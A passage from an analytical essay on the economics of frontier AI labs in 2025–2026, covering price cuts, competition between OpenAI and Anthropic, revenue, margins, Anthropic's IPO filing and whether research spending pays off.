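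### Rivals or lower costs

A price is the cost of serving a customer multiplied by a markup. If a lab cuts its price by 80% and keeps the same markup, its costs must have fallen by 80%. If they fell by less, the markup shrank, most likely because of pressure from rivals. Outsiders rarely know a lab's costs, so they rely on indirect signs, such as whether the lab had time to reduce its costs that much, and whether it cut prices on every product the savings apply to or only where a rival was cheaper.

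OpenAI gave a purely technical explanation for cutting o3's price. LatestLY quotes its announcement: "We optimized our inference stack that serves o3. Same exact model—just cheaper." (The inference stack is the software that runs the model for customers.) OpenAI had launched o3 only about two months before, and at the rate Gundlach and colleagues estimate, better algorithms would lower costs by about 17% in that time. A single engineering breakthrough can exceed the average rate, but an 80% cut is a lot for one to explain.

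The new price was also within six cents of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Before the cut, o3 cost five times as much as Gemini, and Neowin's *OpenAI slashes o3 price by 80%* reported that few developers had adopted it because the alternatives were cheaper. Competition seems to explain the size of the cut better than lower serving costs do, though o3 probably did become cheaper to serve. The same test can't show whether competition explains the price of Opus 4.5, because it was a new model and may have been cheaper to run than Opus 4.1.

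### Price cuts in 2026

Talk of a price war increased in June 2026. Writing for Reuters, Christy (2026), in *OpenAI considers drastic price cuts, anticipating war for users with Anthropic*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI might sharply reduce token prices to win customers from Anthropic. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. A day later, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026) cited its own sources as saying that OpenAI expected Anthropic to cut prices and was considering doing the same, but had not decided. Meanwhile, Anthropic charged more at the top of its range, where its new Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, according to Tech Brew.

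OpenAI did cut prices on 30 July, but mostly on its cheaper models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) announced an 80% cut for GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest current model, and a 20% cut for the mid-range Terra. The price of Sol, the most powerful version, did not change. After the cut, Luna cost $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, or $0.45 blended.

OpenAI again attributed the cuts to efficiency, and this time there is more evidence for it. The Information's *Anthropic’s Invasion of Slack, OpenAI Cuts Inference Costs in Half* (2026) had reported a large saving a month earlier. But at a constant markup, halving the cost would justify only a 50% price cut. OpenAI also described general improvements to the systems that serve its models, so it is hard to see why costs alone would produce cuts of 80%, 20% and nothing. Competition explains the pattern better.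 Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) pointed to pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, and Reuters' *OpenAI cuts prices on smaller models as businesses scrutinize AI spend* (2026) said customers were increasingly wary of the cost of AI.

The 80% cut was less generous than it sounds, because it mostly reversed a price rise OpenAI had made when it launched Luna three weeks before. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* describes the model as roughly corresponding to the earlier "nano" tier, but the size of the cut implies a blended launch price of about $2.25, nearly five times that of GPT-5.4 nano. After the cut, customers got a better model than GPT-5.4 nano for almost exactly the same price.

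By August, Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) was calling it a price war outright. It reported that rising AI bills were pushing companies to limit their use and try Chinese models. Its other example was Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic advertised as costing half as much as Fable 5. But Opus 5 cost the same as Opus 4.8, so customers already using Opus got no price cut.

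OpenAI cut prices further in September. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that the new models cost half as much as the ones they replaced, or less. The new Luna cost $0.20 blended, still more than GPT-5 nano had cost a year earlier, and the new Sol cost $4.

Prices at the top rose just as clearly. OpenAI's standard flagship cost $3.44 when GPT-5 came out. GPT-5.4 cost $5.63, GPT-5.5 cost $11.25 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, cost $20. OpenAI argues that Astra offsets its higher price by needing fewer tokens and fewer retries. At the usual blend, it would have to use about 44% fewer tokens than GPT-5.5 to match its cost per task. Willison (2026) pointed out in *GPT‑6 Astra* that the model's price was the same as that of Anthropic's Fable 5. OpenAI was cutting prices to compete for routine work, but for the hardest work it had matched Anthropic's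 price instead of undercutting it.

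## Did any lab gain a lasting advantage or a profit?

OpenAI and Anthropic both charged more for their best models in late 2026 than a year earlier, which suggests they had some advantage over rivals. That doesn't necessarily contradict Marcus's forecast for 2025, which covered only technical moats, meaning technical leads that take rivals two or three years to match. It did not cover advantages such as capital, computing power, distribution, brand or customers' habits.

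### How long technical leads lasted

The obvious candidate for a technical moat in 2025 was o1, which OpenAI previewed in September 2024. By Epoch's index, DeepSeek and Anthropic nearly matched it within six months, and Google passed it in spring 2025. Mistral, one of the slowest labs, took nineteen months. OpenAI's lead with o1 was therefore shorter than Marcus's two years, even when measured against the slower labs.

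The other candidate for a lasting advantage is coding agents, in which a model reads code, edits it and runs the tests. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company, dates Claude Code to February 2025 and OpenAI's rival products to April and May. By August, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored well above the Claude model launched alongside Claude Code on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI had taken at most six months to pass Anthropic's starting point, although Anthropic had improved its own models by then.

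Marcus was right about technical moats in 2025, but customers switched products more slowly than the technology changed. inter.capital, an investor page whose numbers may be flattering, cites surveys that give Claude 42% to 54% of companies' coding work and OpenAI about 21%. It puts Claude Code's annualized revenue at $1 billion in November 2025 and $2.5 billion three months later, long after OpenAI had a competing agent.

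### What kept the leaders in front

Habryka's objection to the 2024 list also applies to 2025. If the methods are easy to copy, newcomers should sometimes overtake the leaders, and customers should spread out among the labs. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic still led at the end of the year.

Money explains much of this. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) published figures from leaked audited accounts, which the Financial Times verified. OpenAI's expenses to Microsoft in 2025 were $17.2 billion, mostly for research and serving customers, which was more than its entire revenue. Few companies could raise enough to spend this much, so a new lab may know how to train a frontier model and still be unable to pay for it. OpenAI closed a $122 billion funding round in 2026, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*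 (Stan, 2026).

Consumers' habits help too. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, and Google can build Gemini into its search engine, phones and office software. 张 (2026) noted in *OpenAI的高增长，踩刹车了*, on the Chinese business site Huxiu, that ChatGPT Plus, OpenAI's main paid plan, has cost $20 a month since February 2023. OpenAI has since added an $8 plan. Plus subscribers have benefited from far better models at the same price, but not from a price war.

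Business customers look less loyal. Sacra describes companies that use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is better. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than it earned in the previous three months. Most of its revenue therefore depends on customers choosing to stay. So far they have stayed, and existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

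### Who got the revenue

OpenAI's 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to the leaked accounts, about $3 billion more than its target. Anthropic's was $4.585 billion, according to its public filing, so OpenAI had 74% of the two companies' combined revenue.

Annualized revenue, one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, is higher than the year's actual revenue for companies growing this fast. The forecasting group Sage estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had annualized revenue of $30.5 billion in December 2025. Anthropic accounted for about $9 billion of that, and OpenAI presumably for most of the rest. One forecaster had expected a total of about $17 billion. By Sage's figures, the total grew nearly sevenfold in a year, though another estimate of the starting point would make it a little under fivefold.

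The 2024 list predicted modest profits "split 7-10 ways". OpenAI and Anthropic made no profits, and revenue was much more concentrated than an equal split among seven labs would be, with Anthropic earning only about a third as much as OpenAI. Google's share is hard to measure because it sells its models inside much larger businesses, but even a large share would make this a market of only three big sellers.

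Anthropic then overtook OpenAI to rank first in revenue, taking in $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against OpenAI's $6.7 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested in December 2025 that this could happen (Fortune, 2026). Marcus had long argued that OpenAI could not keep its lead, and on this measure he was right.

Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* cautions that Anthropic counts revenue gross, which inflates its figures compared with companies that leave out their resellers' share. But this can hardly explain all of Anthropic's $4.9 billion lead. Nearly half of its revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which would have to keep more than 80% of those sales to erase the lead.

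### Why OpenAI's margin and its losses both grew

OpenAI's gross margin rose, though a price war should have pushed it down. The amounts below are in billions of dollars and come from the leaked accounts, except for gross profit and margin, which are calculated from them.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Gross profit | 1.05 | 5.57 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |
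| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

OpenAI's gross profit rose by $4.5 billion because its revenue grew sharply and its margin improved. But the company raised research spending by $11.4 billion and marketing by $4.6 billion, so its operating loss more than doubled. The net loss attributable to OpenAI was even higher, at $38.5 billion, largely because of accounting charges related to its conversion to a for-profit company.

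The forecast of "modest or nonexistent" profits was correct for OpenAI in 2025, but shrinking gross margins were not the reason. OpenAI spent more on marketing and administration than it made in gross profit, so it would have lost about $1.7 billion even without any research spending.

OpenAI's margin fell in 2026. 张 reported that it was 39% in the first quarter, when the company made $2.2 billion in gross profit and spent $8.6 billion on research. 张 thought the July price cuts might reduce the margin further. The operating loss grew from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second.

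### Anthropic's public accounts

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, on 26 October 2026. An amended version a week later added third-quarter figures. Anthropic uses a measure called compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by total spending on computing and infrastructure. That spending covers training as well as serving customers, so the measure isn't a gross margin, but it shows whether revenue is growing faster than the company's largest expense. Amounts are in billions of dollars, and some first-quarter figures were calculated by subtraction.

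| Period | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of computing | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–September 2025 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 0.58 | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 1.4 | −1.67 |
| Second quarter | 11.6 | 5.6 | 2.08 | +0.97 |
| Third quarter | 17.0 | 9.9 | 1.72 | −0.57 |

In 2025, Anthropic spent more on computing than it received in revenue. Before the company's accounts were public, PitchBook (2026) estimated its gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter of 2026. That estimate may be too low. It implies that serving customers cost about 56% of revenue, but all computing, including training, cost only 48% that quarter. The other costs of serving customers, such as cloud marketplaces' commissions, would have to be substantial to make up the difference.

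Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and lost $567 million in the third. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), the company mainly blamed expensive computing power bought at short notice. Without about $2 billion in charges for matching employees' donations, it would have made a profit.

The amended filing also contains direct evidence of falling prices. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is only 3.5% of third-quarter revenue, but slightly more than the operating loss. Anthropic would roughly have broken even if customers had bought just as much at the old prices, but they would probably have bought less, so the cuts likely cost it less than $600 million.

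Anthropic's net losses are far larger than its operating losses, but they are a poorer guide to how the business is doing. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, of which $72.4 billion came from revaluing notes that convert into shares. The notes rise in value when the company does, and the accounts record the increase as a loss although no cash leaves the company. Much the same must be true of the $42 billion loss for 2025 reported in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026). Anthropic's operating losses since its founding total less than $13.5 billion, judging by a comparison in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

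Anthropic had an operating loss over the first nine months of the year, so Mowshowitz (2026) was generous to call it profitable in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He pointed out that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its operations did bring in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of the year, but that figure leaves out the cost of paying employees in shares, which existing shareholders bear.

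Anthropic has also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, which will be hard to do if growth stops. Of this, $69.8 billion is due within a year. Tully (2026) explains in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that much of the spending is in contracts that Anthropic can't cancel. Sacra estimates Anthropic's annualized revenue in October at $80 billion.

### Marcus's verdict and the investors'

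Marcus (2026) returned to his old argument on 13 November 2026, writing in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that "prices are lower, competition is higher, and profits remain elusive". He allowed one exception, Anthropic's profitable quarter, but attributed it to customers' wild overuse of tokens and heavy subsidies from Elon Musk. He also admitted that inflated valuations had lasted much longer than he expected.

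In *Game over, man?* (2026), Marcus doubted that Anthropic could sell its shares at the price it wanted. AI shares were falling at the time, after Nvidia's chief executive had resigned. Three days later Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a record IPO, according to CBS News (*Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed 17% above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Landymore put the company's valuation at $1.5 trillion, which was less than the $2 trillion some had anticipated but about eight times investors' valuation in September 2025. The new valuation shows that investors expect large profits, which may not come.

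OpenAI is in a weaker position. It filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026, but Parekh (2026), in *AI*, now expects the listing in 2027. Marcus (2026), in *Could this be the Frontier Labs' WeWork moment?*, suggested that OpenAI had delayed partly because such valuations were hard to justify. Landymore, citing the Wall Street Journal's sources, reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier and 20% below what it had hoped for. Its operating loss for the latest quarter was $13.5 billion. According to 张, OpenAI itself forecasts that it will break even in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest.

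### Are the losses an investment?

Anthropic, like Habryka, explains the losses partly as investment. It warns in its prospectus that "our losses will continue as we expect to invest significant resources" in the business. Whether that answers Marcus depends on how long the results of research keep earning money. Training a model is an investment if the model brings in good income for years. But if rivals match it within months and customers leave, the lab has to train another just to keep its place in the market, and research is a running cost like an airline's fuel.

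Annual accounts can't settle this, because they set this year's revenue against the training of next year's models. Accounts for each generation of models would be more useful:

profit on a generation = revenue over its lifetime − cost of serving it − cost of developing it

The development cost would have to include failed experiments, and marketing should be subtracted too. On the crude assumption that OpenAI's 2024 research produced the models it sold in 2025, the company earned $5.57 billion in gross profit on $7.81 billion of research, or 71 cents per dollar, before marketing. Those models may have earned more later, and some of the research was probably for the longer term, so this doesn't prove that the investment was bad, though it doesn't yet look good.

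The next generation of models has more research spending to earn back. OpenAI's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $12.4 billion. At a gross margin of 39%, that gives a gross profit of $4.8 billion, a quarter of what the company spent on research in 2025.

Anthropic's second quarter is better evidence for the investors. Its revenue covered all its operating expenses, including research on future models, so a lab can make money without a technical moat, at least for three months. If Marcus is right about the subsidies, the quarter is weaker evidence than it seems. Accounts showing the market price of the computing power Anthropic used would help settle whether he is right.

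It would also help to know how falling behind affects a lab's revenue. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's models had slipped relative to its rivals' in the third quarter of 2026, but its revenue grew by 47%. OpenAI's sources blamed its flat revenue on the disappointing GPT-6.2, although that model came out only in mid-November and can't explain October. Revenue didn't fall in either case, which suggests that customers don't leave as soon as something better appears, though a few months is a short test. If a lab's revenue held up for a year or two without a leading model, the lab could cut its research budget and still have a business.
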